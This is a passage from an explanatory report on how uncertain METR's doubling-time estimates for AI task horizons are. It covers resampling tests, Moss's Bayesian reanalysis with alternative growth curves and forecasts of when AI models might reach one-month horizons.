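These probabilities are rough, because the formula treats all tasks as equally informative and METR used different AI models for the two lines. Still, luck in drawing tasks from one pool is not a very good explanation for the change, which supports METR's view that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty. Resampling from TH1 could not have revealed that difference, because METR had not yet added the new tasks. The same applies to TH2, whose tasks differ much more from TH1.1's.

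### Disturbing the data in other ways

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much each source of error affected their forecast. They extended the trend line to a horizon of one month, which they defined as 167 working hours. For each source of error, they altered the data 10,000 times and recorded how the forecast date moved. They resampled the tasks, the runs or the AI models, or multiplied every human time by a random factor based on the spread of their contractors' times. They also tried ten combinations of settings for the fit, with and without the family weights and with different strengths of the penalty.

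The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. An estimate based only on AI models from 2024 and 2025 gave a 50% probability of 2027 or earlier. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in it because it came from only seven leading models.

Redrawing the AI models, unlike redrawing the tasks, shows how much the doubling time depends on which models are included. Even with perfectly measured horizons, the points would not lie exactly on a line, because some releases are ahead of the trend and others behind it. In the example with six AI models, the standard regression formula, which uses only the scatter of the points around the line, gives an interval of 106 to 192 days. More AI models would narrow the interval. METR's published intervals don't include this scatter, so they describe how well METR knows the slope for one particular set of AI models.

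A forecast of when AI models will reach a given horizon is much more sensitive to the slope of the trend line than to its level. Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, which is eight doublings short of a month. At 218 days per doubling, AI models would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's horizon were half as long, they would need one more doubling, which would add 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, they would need another 4.8 years.

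Thomas Kwa also reran the forecast with only METR's private tasks, and the 80% interval for a one-month horizon was early 2026 to mid-2047. Having fewer tasks makes the slope less certain. The time remaining is the number of doublings left divided by the slope, so when the slope might be close to zero, the late end of the interval can be decades away. The horizons of the strongest AI models have such distant upper limits for the same reason. The rerun doesn't suggest that growth is slow, but it does show how much of the original forecast's precision came from the public tasks.

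Changing the success rate used to define the horizon made very little difference to the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that it was 204 days for 80% horizons and 207 days for 50% horizons.

### Whether the line is straight

All these intervals assume that log horizon rises in a straight line. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss's Bayesian reanalysis, tested that assumption with a single statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every task, the ability of every AI model and the growth of ability over time. With straight-line growth, Moss got a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days), the same as METR's figure for TH1.1. The 95% credible interval was 3.7 to 5.1 months (about 113 to 155 days). If the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true doubling time is in that range.

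Moss then replaced the straight line with three other shapes: a quadratic curve that bends upwards, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve that levels off. All four fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them. But they imply very different futures:

| Growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
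|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

Moss seems to count a month as a twelfth of a year, so these dates are not comparable with Kwa and colleagues' forecast for 167 hours. The S-curve almost never reaches either horizon.

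With a straight-line trend, the interval for when agents reach a one-month horizon is only 14 months wide, yet the average dates from the power law and the quadratic curve both fall before it begins. The interval accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope but not about whether the trend is straight. Moss thinks the credible intervals are too narrow even if the trend's shape is right, because the reanalysis, like METR's analysis, treats the times humans take to complete the tasks as known.

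METR defends the exponential trend on its horizon page by pointing out that the trend fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either a horizon that grows by the same number of minutes each month or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This is good evidence against those two shapes, but it doesn't rule out the gentler curves that Moss tried, and it leaves out every AI model released after March 2025.

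Kwa replied to Moss that the older data would probably support the straight line or a power law that bends slightly upwards. Moss refitted all four shapes to the combined data from TH1 and TH1.1, and their scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. But with the older AI models included, the trend had a kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. Moss thought that two straight lines joined at around the release of o1 would look better than one, but did not fit them. If the trend did change there, the 196-day doubling time is an average of a slower rate and a faster one, and AI models may never have progressed at the average rate for long.

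The original paper already had some evidence of this, as the horizon of o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for breaks in several measures of AI progress and found an acceleration in three of them, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress on another test, WeirdML V2, had not accelerated in the same way, but Epoch AI had only about a year of its data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. A doubling time since 2024 may describe current progress better than the long-run figure does, but it also relies on limited data because it includes fewer AI models, and people chose the starting date after seeing the speed-up.

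Moss's other main claim, that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten, matters less for the doubling time. Moss put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15, arguing that very hard tasks pull down the average success rate at each length. Kwa and Barry answered that METR's curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, and Moss conceded that the original description of METR's method was wrong. Barry's Bayesian version gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI models, so it is unsettled whether METR's estimates are too high or too low. Either correction would mostly move the trend line up or down, with little effect on its slope, which determines the doubling time. In Moss's results for straight-line growth, Moss's correction delays a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030.

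Past data can't show whether the trend will continue, whichever curve fits them best. Kwa and colleagues gave reasons it could speed up or slow down. Training AI models to act as agents may have given horizons a one-time boost since 2024, and limits on computing power could slow growth, while AI models that do AI research could speed it up. An AI model that could do at least half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite 50% horizon, so the trend would have to become faster than exponential to reach that point. Kwa and colleagues' two-year interval leaves out such changes and doubts about whether the results carry over to real work, which they said accounted for most of their uncertainty.
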